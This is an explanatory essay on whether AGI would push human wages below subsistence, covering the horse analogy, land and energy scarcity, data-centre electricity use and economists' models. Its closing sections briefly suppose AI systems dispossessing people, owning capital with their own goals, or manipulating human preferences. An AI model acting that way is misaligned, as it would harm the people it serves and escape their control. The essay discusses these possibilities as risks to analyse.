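The number of horses in the United States has partly recovered since 1960, when it was 3 million, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024). A government survey counted 5.3 million horses and related animals in 1999, and US Equestrian's *Most Comprehensive Horse Study Ever* gives an industry estimate of 9.2 million for 2005. The number then fell to 7.2 million in 2017, according to American Horse Publications' *Results from the 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study Released*, and to about 6.6 million in 2023, a quarter of the 1918 peak.

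Part of the recovery may come from differences in counting, because the industry estimates rely on household surveys while the government's regular census covers only working farms. Either way, people now keep most horses for sport, recreation or therapy, though a few still pull ploughs for Amish farmers or herd cattle on ranches. Owners who ride for pleasure pay for the feed out of other income, so their horses don't have to compete with tractors.

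### Leontief's warning

The comparison between horses and workers is most closely associated with the economist Wassily Leontief. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) used it to criticise output per worker as a measure of productivity. If a farm's harvest stays constant while tractors replace its horses, the harvest per horse keeps rising until the last horse is gone, even though horses are becoming less useful. Rising output per worker therefore does not prove that workers are becoming more valuable.

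Leontief made an early version of the upkeep objection in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reposted. He wrote that giving horses less oats could delay their replacement by tractors, just as lower wages could delay automation. But rations and wages can fall only so far, while machines can keep improving.

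Leontief's forecasts of unemployment were less successful. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes his 1982 prediction that computers would take over white-collar jobs, starting with simple mental tasks, and that human labour would cease to be the main factor of production. US unemployment passed 10% that year, and Leontief thought it was on a long upward trend, but it has mostly stayed far below 10% since.

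The computers of the 1980s affected workers more as railways affected horses than as tractors did, taking over some tasks and creating work in others. This is a good reason to distrust predictions that any particular machine will make workers redundant. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because horses also did well for about 70 years after the Liverpool and Manchester railway opened, before machines replaced them.

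Leontief thought people could avoid the fate of horses. "Human beings are not horses", he wrote in 1979, because they can reason and vote. He joked that horses with votes could have persuaded Congress to keep them at pasture as a matter of national defence. For people, he wanted governments to shorten working hours and top up wages with other income.

### Whether AI is a perfect substitute for people

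In *What About The Horses?*, the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argues that people would fare better in markets than horses did, even without such policies, because people are not perfect substitutes for AI, can use new technology, and own the machines. He had earlier claimed that AGI would not make human labour worthless. Some critics accepted this but replied that labour might still be worth less than it costs to live.

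Tabarrok calls two inputs perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. An AI system that could do the work of ten programmers would be a perfect substitute for people only if it could also do the work of exactly ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. He thinks engines came close to being perfect substitutes for horses, because they were about 100 times better at everything, but that AI's lead over people will vary from task to task. He points out that even people are not perfect substitutes for each other. When the pay of graduates rises by 1% relative to that of other workers, employers reduce the ratio of graduates to other workers by slightly less than 2%. If the two groups were perfect substitutes, employers would stop hiring graduates altogether.

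The history of farming doesn't support his description of horses. Early tractors could plough, but they couldn't cultivate between rows of growing crops until a new design appeared in 1924. They were poor at hauling until manufacturers fitted rubber tyres in the 1930s. Olmstead and Rhode report that in 1940, 53% of American farms had horses or mules but no tractor, 19% had both, and fewer than 5% had only tractors. For decades, horses were imperfect substitutes for tractors, and they lost their remaining work as tractors improved.

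One critic compared a horse with an engine that has 100 times its power but only ten times its torque, or turning force. The critic concluded that a buyer who needs either one will choose the engine, but that depends on the price. If the engine costs $100 a day, it supplies one horse's worth of torque for $10, so a horse that costs less than $10 a day to keep is the better buy for torque. If the horse costs $15 a day, the engine is the better buy for both. In general, a worker is worth keeping only if their upkeep costs less than having the machine do the same work, at the task where the machine's lead is smallest. Restrepo's winemakers earn more than his bakers for the same reason.

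Tabarrok's argument shows that better machines can make a worker's output more useful. In an example from Tim H, a horse can plough one acre a day or carry 5 ton-miles of goods, while a tractor can plough five acres or carry 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, it saves the tractor a fifth of a day, enough to carry another 10 ton-miles. If the tractor could carry 100 ton-miles a day, the same ploughing would let it carry another 20. But if the price of carrying goods also fell by three-quarters, those 20 ton-miles would be worth half as much as the original 10, and the horse would earn half as much. Tabarrok accepts that this could happen to people too, so his case for higher wages depends on the other two differences.

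### New technology and who it is for

Food has become much cheaper, but farmers can still make a living because machines such as tractors let each of them produce much more. Tabarrok expects AI to speed up the invention of such tools, which horses could not operate. He adds that wages have risen even though the number of people competing for work has grown rapidly, and other people are much closer substitutes for a worker than AI is.

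But those extra people also needed food and housing, so they could not work for less than subsistence for long. AI systems have no such limit. Horses also benefited from technology that people designed for them, such as canals. Tools will keep raising wages only if inventors and investors continue to make them for people.

In the discussion of the horse history, Tim H offered a simple model of this problem. Investors can either buy equipment for people or build fully automatic plants that make the same goods. Let *h* be the yearly improvement in technology for people and *r* the yearly improvement in automatic plants. If labour receives two-thirds of the income from the work that people do, the model implies that wages grow each year by about

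*(3h − r)/2*

If technology for people improves by 2% a year and automatic plants improve by 10%, wages in the model fall by 2% a year and halve in about 35 years. They fall because automatic plants offer a higher return, so investors spend less on equipment for each worker. Wages avoid falling only if technology for people improves at least a third as fast as automation. This gives a precise condition for Tabarrok's optimism about tools, although the model has only one kind of good and so leaves out services that customers want from a person.

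### Who spends the gains

Tabarrok's last difference is that people own AI and will spend the extra income it brings them. Tractors also made people richer, but people spent the money on things horses couldn't make. He expects AI's owners to spend much of their extra income on whatever is hardest to automate, which will often be human work. He grants that his argument is not a mathematical proof. It would fail, for example, if fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence took many jobs without adding much to technology or incomes.

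If AGI could do every task, owners would have reason to pay a living wage mainly for work they specifically wanted a person to do. If they were happy for robots to clean their rooms, their spending would not help someone whose only skill was cleaning rooms. Ownership protects the owners themselves much more reliably. With hardware at $6 a unit, a person who owned the acre in the earlier example could keep growing food there, or lease it to a machine owner for $40 a day and buy food. A landless person who cleaned rooms would have at most $10 a day to buy the same food.

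## Competition for land and energy

As machines multiply, their owners will bid for more farmland, which will raise the price of food for a cleaner who owns no land. Matthew Barnett analyzed this problem for a whole economy in a January 2025 essay for Epoch AI. He concludes that if AI can do every kind of work, shortages of land and energy will probably push wages below subsistence in the long run, even if wages rise at first.

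### A thousand times as much labour on the same land

Barnett starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

*Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ*

Here *Y* is total output, *L* is labour by both people and AI systems, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. Land stands for any fixed factor, meaning an input that investment cannot increase. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* are positive and add up to one. Each equals the share of total income that its input earns, so landowners receive 10% of all income if *c* is 0.1.

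Because the exponents add up to one, doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output and leaves wages unchanged. Barnett illustrates this with an exact copy of Earth, which would have the same people, tools and land and so produce as much as the original. But investors can't build more land. If they multiply only labour and capital, each worker has less land to work with and adds less to output.

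If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *n*, wages are divided by *nᶜ*. Barnett does not put values on the exponents, but a few invented ones show how much depends on land's share. In this table, labour and capital grow a thousandfold while technology stays the same:

| Land's share of income | Wage compared with before | Total output and land rent | Improvement in technology that would keep wages level |
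|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Same | Output 1,000 times, no rent | None |
| 10% | About half | Both about 500 times | Twofold |
| 30% | About an eighth | Both about 126 times | Eightfold |

The first row matches Restrepo's result that wages level off as compute grows, because he also assumes that nothing else is scarce.

These wages are measured in units of the economy's average output. But workers have to buy food and housing, which may need more land than most goods. Suppose land accounts for 10% of costs across the economy and 30% of the cost of food. After the thousandfold expansion, food would cost about four times as much relative to other goods. With wages also halved, an hour of work would buy about an eighth as much food. Land's share of the cost of necessities therefore matters more to a poor worker than its share of costs in the whole economy.

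### If AI grows faster than factories and railways

Wages could also fall long before land ran short, because the number of AI workers could grow faster than the supply of factories, roads and equipment for them to use. Barnett points out that doubling the US railway network would take a huge amount of planning and permitting, while the world's supply of compute doubles every few years.

Suppose labour earns 60% of income, capital 30% and land 10%. If labour grows a thousandfold and capital doesn't grow at all, wages fall to about a sixteenth of their old level. If capital grows a hundredfold, they fall to a quarter, and if it also grows a thousandfold, they recover to half. Much of the initial fall is therefore temporary if capital catches up, but a worker with no savings might not be able to wait for the recovery.

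Barnett considers this version of the argument imprecise, because AI would also help build the missing factories and do research that improves technology. He thinks these effects could plausibly keep wages stable or rising for many years after AGI is widely used.

### Innovation and its limits

A similar scarcity of land held down wages before the Industrial Revolution. Populations grew until farmland was scarce and most people earned barely enough to live on, as the English economist Thomas Malthus described in 1798. Over the past two centuries or so, innovation has outpaced population growth, and wages have risen.

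Barnett expects AI to prolong this success before ending it. At first, a larger population of AI researchers would produce more inventions, which would raise wages faster than scarcity lowers them. To keep wages level, technology has to improve at roughly land's share (*c*) times the growth rate of labour and capital. If both grow by 30% a year, technology has to improve by about 2.7% a year when land's share is 10%, and by 8.2% when it is 30%.

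In the second phase, technology approaches physical limits while the number of AI workers keeps rising. Barnett calculates that if productivity grew by just 1% a year, it would be about 10¹²⁹ times higher after 30,000 years, a multiple far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Productivity growth must therefore slow at some point.

That calculation doesn't establish when wages would fall below their present level, so Barnett's long-run conclusion is much more secure than any date for it. Over a century, growth of 1% a year multiplies productivity by only 2.7. Suppose technology can improve another hundredfold before it reaches its limits. If land's share is 30%, wages fall below their present level once labour and capital have grown by a factor of about 5 million, which takes 22 doublings. If the share is 10%, it takes 66 doublings.

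Barnett nevertheless puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These odds are his personal judgements, not results of the equation. They allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AI with management. He considers the 20-year figure fairly low and attributes this to his tentative optimism that new technology will keep making human work more productive.

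The odds apply only to wages. Barnett expects that people could live well on investments, government support and charity, and he says he is broadly optimistic about human welfare. He also warns that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, and then could not fall back on wages.

### Why wages might not stop at subsistence

In Malthus's time, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because hunger shrank the population, which made labour scarcer and pushed wages back up. AI workers remove this floor because their numbers can keep growing at wages too low for a person to live on.

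Suppose a person needs $10,000 a year to live and earns $30,000, while an AI system that does the same work costs $4,000 a year to build and run. Investors can make $26,000 a year on each additional system, so they build more. Each one lowers the wage a little, but building more remains profitable until the wage falls to $4,000, which is less than the person needs to live. In the long run, wages depend on the cost of the cheapest person or AI system that can do the job.

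The same scarcity would make AI more expensive to run, since it needs energy and somewhere to put the hardware. If its cost rose to $12,000 while a person's stayed at $10,000, people could live on their wages. So Barnett's conclusion holds only if AI gets more work out of the same land and energy than a person does. He thinks this is likely even if computer hardware never becomes more efficient than the brain, because people get tired and lose concentration.

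### Wages and rents together

In this model, landowners gain while workers lose. On the imaginary island, 100 people earn $3 million in wages. Suppose that $500,000 of the island's $5 million income is land rent. With land's share at 10%, total wages fall to about $1.5 million after the thousandfold expansion, and land rent rises to about $250 million.

An islander whose land used to bring in $30 a year would now receive about $15,000 from it, enough to replace the lost half of their wage. Islanders without land would each have to live on $15,000 a year while food became more expensive.

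Restrepo's proof that workers as a group cannot lose from AGI imagines some of them moving to a zone without it. The proof fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land, but he argues that it still holds for wages and rents combined. Suppose a tenth of the people move to the zone and take a tenth of the land with them. They can produce what they produced before AI, so in an efficient economy the same people and land must earn at least that much outside the zone.

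Restrepo infers that AGI cannot make people collectively worse off, because they own the land just as they own their labour. This conclusion applies only to people as a group. Unlike labour, which everyone has, land is something many people don't own, and they could still end up worse off unless someone shares the rent with them. The same is true of a country whose land belongs largely to foreigners.

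His other reply is that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Taller buildings, better crops and new power stations all effectively do this. In Barnett's equation, if land's share is 30% and the usable supply grows tenfold, wages fall to a quarter of their old level instead of an eighth. To prevent any fall, the supply would have to grow a thousandfold, as labour and capital do.

### Korinek and Stiglitz on AI and Malthus

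The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz had reached much the same result several years earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2018). They compare an economy in which investment can increase every input with one that needs something irreplaceable, such as land. In the first, wages need not fall when machines can replace workers, as long as other capital keeps up. In the second, real wages eventually fall and the owners of the scarce input take the gains.

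They add that workers can end up worse off even if production needs no land. Wages might still buy as many manufactured goods as before, while rich owners of machines bid up the price of housing near city centres. Workers would then have to live further out and spend more time commuting.

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models an economy in which people and AI agents both need resources to survive and multiply. A person's needs hardly change over generations, while AI agents need less and less to do the same work. At first the agents mostly need things that people have little use for, such as silicon, and people gain from trading with them. As the agents multiply, they also compete with people for land and energy. The human population could then shrink without anyone starving, because couples who could not afford enough space or education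 for children would have fewer.

Korinek and Stiglitz are less pessimistic about what governments could do. A tax on wages or machines may discourage people from working or investing, but a tax on land rent does not reduce the amount of land. On the island, a 0.6% tax on land rent would raise about $1.5 million, enough to replace all the lost wages. The rate would have to be somewhat higher to cover the rise in food prices as well.

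Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest giving people land and energy rights that they cannot sell to AI systems. Otherwise, a landowner might accept a high price, spend the money, and then be unable to buy the land back. Such rights would create what they call a human "reservation" within an economy dominated by AI. Both remedies assume that AI systems and their owners continue to respect the law.

High land prices would also encourage inventors to find ways to use less land. If land is hard to replace with other inputs, the model implies that research eventually concentrates on saving it, and that the economy grows only as fast as this research succeeds. This research would slow the fall in wages, but wouldn't stop it if AI workers multiplied faster than inventors saved land.

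### Smith's exception for energy

Noah Smith's case for well-paid human jobs relies on a limit that affects only AI, but people need energy too. Smith concedes that AI might become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. If companies could make more compute just by using more energy, people might starve so that more AI could run. In the 2026 repost, he calls this the real economic danger of AI, ahead of job loss.

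Smith writes that markets have done something similar by directing local resources to rich people far away. For example, agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Historians also think that growing cash crops worsened a famine in India in the late 19th century, when millions died.

The Colorado River illustrates the importance of owning a scarce resource, which the island example also suggests. States and farms hold rights to much of the water under old legal agreements, and many of the farms would lose it to cities if it went to the highest bidder. The river is therefore a poor example of competition by price. The Indian case is closer to Barnett's argument, since poor people could not outbid distant customers for the use of the land around them. But drought and the colonial government's decisions also contributed to the deaths,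 so the case does not show what prices alone would have done.

Smith expects governments to step in before AI's demand for energy causes deaths, and he favours legal limits on how much energy and land data centres can use. Whether such limits are needed soon depends on how much data centres use.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025. They consumed 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. World consumption that year was 28,600 TWh, according to the agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world total.

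These figures include data centres that store email or stream films. Energy use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for data centres as a whole. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, but people now use AI for heavier tasks. Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

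The 17% increase amounts to about 70 TWh of the roughly 830 TWh rise in world electricity use. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings were still the main sources of growth. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), says that in its annual outlook, published in November 2026, the IEA expects cooling to account for more than 40% of the growth in world energy demand to 2035. In emerging economies outside China, about 85% of households face high temperatures and fewer than 20% own an air conditioner. So far, people's own needs are adding much more to world demand than AI is.

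Data centres use a larger share of electricity in the United States, though estimates differ. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. The team, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, counts the computing equipment that companies have bought and models how much power each device draws. For 2025, Canary Media reports nearly 313 TWh, and The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* gives an IEA figure of roughly 7%. An increase from 192 to 313 TWh would be 63% growth in one year, so much of the difference probably comes from how the organisations count.

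In its central projection, the Berkeley team estimates that US data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%. They would account for about a third of the growth in US electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* lists seven states, including Arizona and Wyoming, where data centres could use more than 20% of the state's electricity, according to the Electric Power Research Institute.

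### Household bills

Some American households already pay more for electricity because of data centres. From December 2026, a typical household supplied by PECO, a Pennsylvania utility with about 1.7 million customers, pays $8.91 (5.36%) more a month. Edwards (2026), in *Pennsylvania’s Largest Utility Company Raising Prices Due to Data Centers*, reports that PECO attributes the increase to demand growing faster than supply and to power stations closing. PJM, which runs the regional wholesale market, says high prices are mainly due to data centres.

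Much of the pressure comes through PJM's capacity auctions, which pay power stations to be available in a future year. *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), written for the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, reports that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–2025 to $329.17 for 2026–2027. Customers of Illinois's two big utilities now pay 29% to 50% more for their electricity supply than two years ago, which Sherman attributes largely to the auctions. Capacity makes up about a fifth of the supply charge, so an elevenfold price rise would explain an increase of about 22%, which is most of the lower figure but less than half of the higher one. Fuel prices may also have contributed, since the war in the Middle East has disrupted gas markets and made electricity more expensive to generate in many regions.

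New demand can also make electricity cheaper, because a grid has large costs that hardly change with the amount of power it carries. If a utility spends $100 million a year to deliver a billion kilowatt-hours, it has to charge 10 cents for each. If a data centre raises sales by 50% and costs by only 20%, the price can fall to 8 cents. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) argues that bills should fall in such cases, but that some utilities calculate their rates from new costs and old, lower sales figures. The IEA expects lower prices where the system has spare capacity and higher ones where supply is already tight, as it is in PJM's region.

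### Shortages that investment can end

A shortage of power stations differs from a shortage of land because companies can build more power stations. Suppose data centres would pay up to 50 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity and a new plant can supply it for 8 cents. While the plants are under construction, the price might climb towards 50 cents and households would suffer. Once there were enough plants, competition would bring the price back to about 8 cents, however much the data centres were willing to pay. The price would stay high only if something prevented further building, such as a lack of sites or fuel.

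The high capacity prices in PJM's region therefore resemble Barnett's short-run case, in which AI grows faster than the equipment it needs, and are weak evidence for his long-run case. Still, the short run can last for years. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and developers who plan to avoid slow grid connections by generating their own power now have trouble getting turbines.

Memory chips are also in short supply. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, a fast and specialised kind, and the IEA expects a shortage that began in late 2025 or early 2026 to last until at least the end of 2027. Smith's argument depends on this kind of limit, because the shortage holds back AI and people don't need high-bandwidth memory to survive. Phones and laptops may become more expensive, since manufacturers can use some of the same production capacity to make memory for them. But chipmakers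 can build more factories, so this protection for human workers is temporary too.

### Land and water

Data centres themselves take up little land. By 2027, a rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The land needed to generate that power is a better measure of how much AI competes with farming for land.

If a square kilometre of solar farm produces about 90 million kilowatt-hours a year, supplying all the world's data centres in 2025 would take about 5,400 square kilometres, an area equal to roughly 0.03% of the world's cropland. Gas and nuclear plants would need much less land.

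Data centres also use water for cooling. Evaporating a litre and a half removes about one kilowatt-hour of heat. At that rate, if every data centre relied on evaporation for all its cooling, together they would use about 0.7 cubic kilometres of water a year, compared with roughly 2,800 that the world's farms take from rivers, lakes and wells. Power stations use additional water to generate the data centres' electricity, but the total would still be far less than farming uses. As with electricity, local effects can be much larger. Sherman reports that people in Illinois have packed public meetings to complain about noise, pollution and the depletion of local water.

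### How far prices would have to rise

Barnett's argument requires the cost of living to overtake wages, and present effects are far too small for that. PECO's increase raises a typical household's annual electricity bill by about $107, to around $2,100. If a worker earns $30,000 and needs $10,000 to live, electricity bills alone would have to rise more than tenfold to use up the difference. Higher energy prices would also make food and other goods more expensive, so a smaller rise might be enough, but PECO's 5% would not be.

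Data centres could outbid households for electricity. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, all the electricity they used in 2025 would have cost about $39 billion. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion that year, and the IEA expects them to invest 75% more in 2026. If the price of electricity doubled, their costs would rise modestly, while many households would have to cut back. AI uses a small share of electricity today because there are few data centres, so that share is a poor measure of how much their owners could pay.

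Data centres could also come to need much more land within Barnett's hundred years. If their electricity use kept growing by 17% a year, it would increase a thousandfold in about 44 years, and supplying it with today's solar farms would take an area equal to a third of the world's cropland. Such growth may well stop sooner. The IEA projects slower growth to 2030, and companies may run out of profitable uses for AI. Companies could also put the panels in deserts or find sources of energy that need less space. If they did want farmland, its owners could sell or lease it at a high price, but workers without land would have to pay more for food while AI was also pushing down their wages.

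## Whether AI systems can be treated as workers in a labour market

Most arguments about jobs and AI assume a lawful, open market, where a cleaner can lose an acre of land because a machine owner bids more for it. They borrow from labour economics, which studies workers whose numbers change slowly, who own their labour, who can turn down a job, and whose property the state protects. The first assumption fails once companies can manufacture AI systems, because the number of workers can then change quickly. Whether the other assumptions hold depends on law and power.

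### Workers that a factory can make

When hospitals need more nurses, pay can stay high for years, because training a nurse takes time and raising a new worker takes even longer. Once one AI system has learned nursing, every copy can do it, so a hospital that wants another AI nurse needs only a computer and a robot to run it on. A shortage would last only until enough hardware was built.

Copying also makes competitors harder to count. A thousand copies of one system could be a thousand rival workers or, if one company owns them all, a single seller. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, report that independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, in experiments and in real markets such as German petrol retail. If AI sellers did the same, customers would pay more, but human workers could earn more. For example, if an AI system cost $1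 an hour to run and all its sellers charged $15, a person doing equally good work could earn up to $15 an hour instead of $1.

### Byrnes's trilemma

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) that two economic principles, each with a long record of success, give opposite answers about what would happen to the price of the chips, electricity and remotely operated robots that make up an AGI.

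When the population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new productive things to do and labour keeps its value. This is why economists reject the idea that there is a fixed amount of work, known as the lump of labour fallacy. If the same principle applied to AGI, a huge number of AI workers would keep finding valuable work, so AGI would stay expensive. People would then keep a well-paid niche alongside it, as less skilled workers do today alongside more skilled ones.

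The other principle is about products. If demand for socks quadruples, their price rises until manufacturers build new factories, then returns to roughly its old level, or falls below it as manufacturers gain experience. If this applied to AGI, AGI would become cheap, and people competing with it could not earn enough to eat.

AGI is both a worker and a product, and its price can't be both permanently high and permanently low. Companies can profit by making more AGI while the price is high, and by finding new uses for it while the price is low. Byrnes concludes that these two processes would reinforce each other, and that the world economy would grow by far more than 100% a year. This contradicts the principle that economies do not grow explosively.

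Byrnes gives up the third principle, but an economist could instead give up one of the others. Each choice has different consequences for human workers:

| Principle that fails | Why it might fail | Price of AI | Human wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| More workers keep finding valuable work | Useful tasks run out, as they can in Garicano's model | Low | Low |
| More demand eventually makes a product cheaper | Something limits the production of compute, as Smith supposes | High | Can stay high, unless the same shortage makes food expensive |
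| Economies do not grow explosively | New work and new chips both multiply quickly | Depends on which multiplies faster | Depends on the price of AI |

The race between supply and demand in the last row can greatly change the price of AI work. Suppose an hour of AI work costs $20 at first, and the price then moves in proportion to demand divided by supply. If supply doubles every year while demand grows by half, the price after ten years is about $1.13. If demand doubles every year while supply grows by half, the price is about $355. The amount of AI work increases about 1,000-fold in the first case and 58-fold in the second, so fast growth alone does not determine what happens to human pay.

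Byrnes leaves the outcome open in his main argument, but guesses in a footnote that superhuman AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour at 2025 prices, based on how much computation a human brain does. Other estimates of the brain's computing power imply much higher costs. In the range Restrepo uses, matching one person takes roughly one to a thousand Nvidia H100 chips. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, an hour of AI work costs between $2 and $2,000. Few people could earn a living competing with AI at $2 an hour, but at $2,000 most jobs would be safe until compute became much cheaper.

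### High pay in a much larger economy

Several readers questioned whether cheap AGI would leave workers starving. The best objection is that whether a wage is "high" or "low" depends on how it is measured. Suppose total output rises a thousandfold and a worker's wage buys three times as many goods as before. The worker is much better off, but the wage as a share of total output has fallen to 0.3% of its old level. One reader expected people to live in luxury by today's standards, with wealth that was insignificant compared with that of capital owners. Byrnes basically agreed, provided that some people own capital, nobody fears violence or expropriation, and governments can enforce laws that protect people.

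The reader made an exception for housing. If rents rose with total output, the same worker could afford three times as many manufactured goods but only 0.3% as much land. The objection is therefore strongest for goods that machines can make without limit and weak for anything that needs scarce land.

Another exchange was about whether the presence of better workers harms everyone else. Byrnes illustrated the first principle with Bob, an excellent employee whose roommate Alice is better in every way. Bob still gets a good job because the economy can use them both. A reader answered that people would be more like Carl, a bottom-percentile worker who struggles to find any job today. The same reader imagined an economy with 100 AI systems for every person, where the unemployment rate would be about 1% if every AI system had work and no person did.

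A third reader thought time would resolve the contradiction, since the newest AI would be expensive while two-year-old AI was cheap. But that would not protect most workers, because a bookkeeper, for example, competes with the cheapest system that can keep books, whatever the newest one costs.

### What economics courses leave out

Byrnes returned to the subject in August 2025 with *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*. Byrnes first objects that economists classify AGI as capital, like an injection-moulding machine, although it could start companies and learn new jobs as people do. Byrnes also objects that they expect the market for AGI to settle into equilibrium, and compares AGI to a cyanobacterium, in effect a factory that uses sunlight and common materials to build a copy of itself within a day.

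The third complaint is that a technology that becomes very cheap may add little to GDP even if it transforms daily life, so modest growth figures would not prove that AGI had changed little. Lastly, Byrnes argues that economics courses teach students to compare trade with isolation, and so to overlook that killing people and taking their property is sometimes more profitable than either.

One reader replied that supply and demand can balance at every moment even while both keep growing, and that economists have long studied this kind of growth. In Restrepo's model, for example, compute grows without limit and its price still levels off. The reader also thought that most economists ignore AGI because they don't expect it, rather than because of how they think about capital. Byrnes answered that many economists have never considered AGI a real possibility.

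The economist Tom Cunningham gives this complaint some support. In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), he admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. That is only one person's experience, however, and Korinek, Restrepo and others have modelled full automation, so the complaint is fairer as a description of how economists usually work than of what their models can handle.

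### Who owns the worker

A nurse whose work is worth $50 an hour and who needs $10 an hour to live can keep the difference. Investors cannot profit by producing more nurses, because no one can legally own a nurse. When an AI nurse does the same work, the $50 goes to its owner, who has a reason to build another. Human wages therefore stay above the cost of producing a worker partly because people own themselves.

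In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit discusses the distinction economic models usually make between capital, which people can own and accumulate, and labour, which nobody can own. This distinction was less clear in slave economies, where it is debatable whether enslaved people counted as labour or capital. AI systems could multiply like capital while making decisions and learning like labour, and Kulveit notes that they might belong to people or to themselves.

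AI systems also need not dislike work or fear hunger. Hadfield and Koh point out that someone who bargains through a representative often does better if the representative is less desperate for a deal, and that designers could in theory choose an AI agent's preferences freely. An employer could therefore negotiate wages through an agent designed to be always willing to walk away, while the worker on the other side needs the wage to buy food.

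### The option to refuse

Comparative advantage also depends on each party being able to refuse to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates this with Ricardo's own example, in which England and Portugal agree to specialise only on terms at least as good as making their own cloth and wine. Ricardo compares trading with being left alone, so his comparison applies only to parties who can choose to be left alone.

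The post then describes a hypothetical dictator of England who conquers Portugal. The dictator should still have the Portuguese make wine and the English make cloth, because that is still the most efficient division of work. Portugal would work 160 hours instead of 170, as under free trade, but the dictator could keep all the wine and send no cloth in return. If the Portuguese refused, they would be killed rather than left to supply themselves. Comparative advantage still shows which work each side should do, but it no longer gives the weaker side any share of what they produce.

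Horses were in much the same position as the conquered Portuguese. A person who can refuse a job but has no land is somewhere between a conquered person and someone who trades freely. No one can force that person to work, but if they refuse, they will go hungry unless someone else feeds them.

### European settlement of the Americas

Yudkowsky uses the European settlement of the Americas to show that Ricardo did not prove trading with people is always more profitable than taking their land. Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, but the land might be worth more to Europeans than anything its owners could sell them. The horse post adds that a stronger party may gain from trade but gain even more from conquest, and that the balance of strength can change.

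The history fits this fairly well. For about two centuries, the Hudson's Bay Company bought furs from Indigenous trappers in what is now northern Canada. The trappers were skilled at getting furs and few Europeans wanted to farm there, so the company had more to gain from their work than from their land.

The Cherokee in the American Southeast also traded with Europeans for generations, mainly in deerskins. By the late 1820s they had farms, a written constitution, and treaties with the United States that recognised their territory. But settlers wanted the land for cotton, and prospectors had found gold on it. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee off their land, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

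In the Andes, Spain took people's labour as well. From the 1570s, colonial officials made villages send men to work in the silver mines at Potosí. Native people had a comparative advantage in something in all three places, but this did not stop settlers from taking Cherokee land or Spain from forcing men into the mines. The Cherokee case is especially worrying for people who expect to live off their property, because the Cherokee had legal title and a favourable court ruling.

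The comparison with AI is imperfect. Epidemics killed far more Native people than forced removals did, and left the survivors less able to resist. Settlers also arrived with their own aims, whereas developers try to choose the aims of AI systems, though they don't always succeed. The history shows that gains from trade do not prevent dispossession, but we cannot use it to estimate how likely AI systems are to attempt dispossession.

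### Models that assume today's institutions

Kulveit argues that most economic models of a world with AGI take today's institutions for granted. Owning something often means that a state or company lists the owner in a database. That record is worth something only if the state can detect violations, has the force to stop them, and wants to do so, which means economists who assume secure property are making a prediction about politics.

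Most economic models also include only human consumers, so a company's profits eventually pay for something a person wants. AI systems that owned capital and had their own goals would be consumers too. Human preferences are also fairly stable in these models, but much more capable AI might influence people as easily as a parent influences a five-year-old. Kulveit suggests that the law might have to protect adults from some kinds of influence, as it now protects children.

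Kulveit illustrates the danger with a forecast that depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right. If the forecast fails when any of them is wrong, it has only a 0.6% chance of holding. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, and not every wrong assumption would overturn a result. For example, if AI systems became consumers, that would not stop the share of income going to human workers from falling, but it would overturn the claim that people as a group must gain, because that claim relies on people owning the machines.

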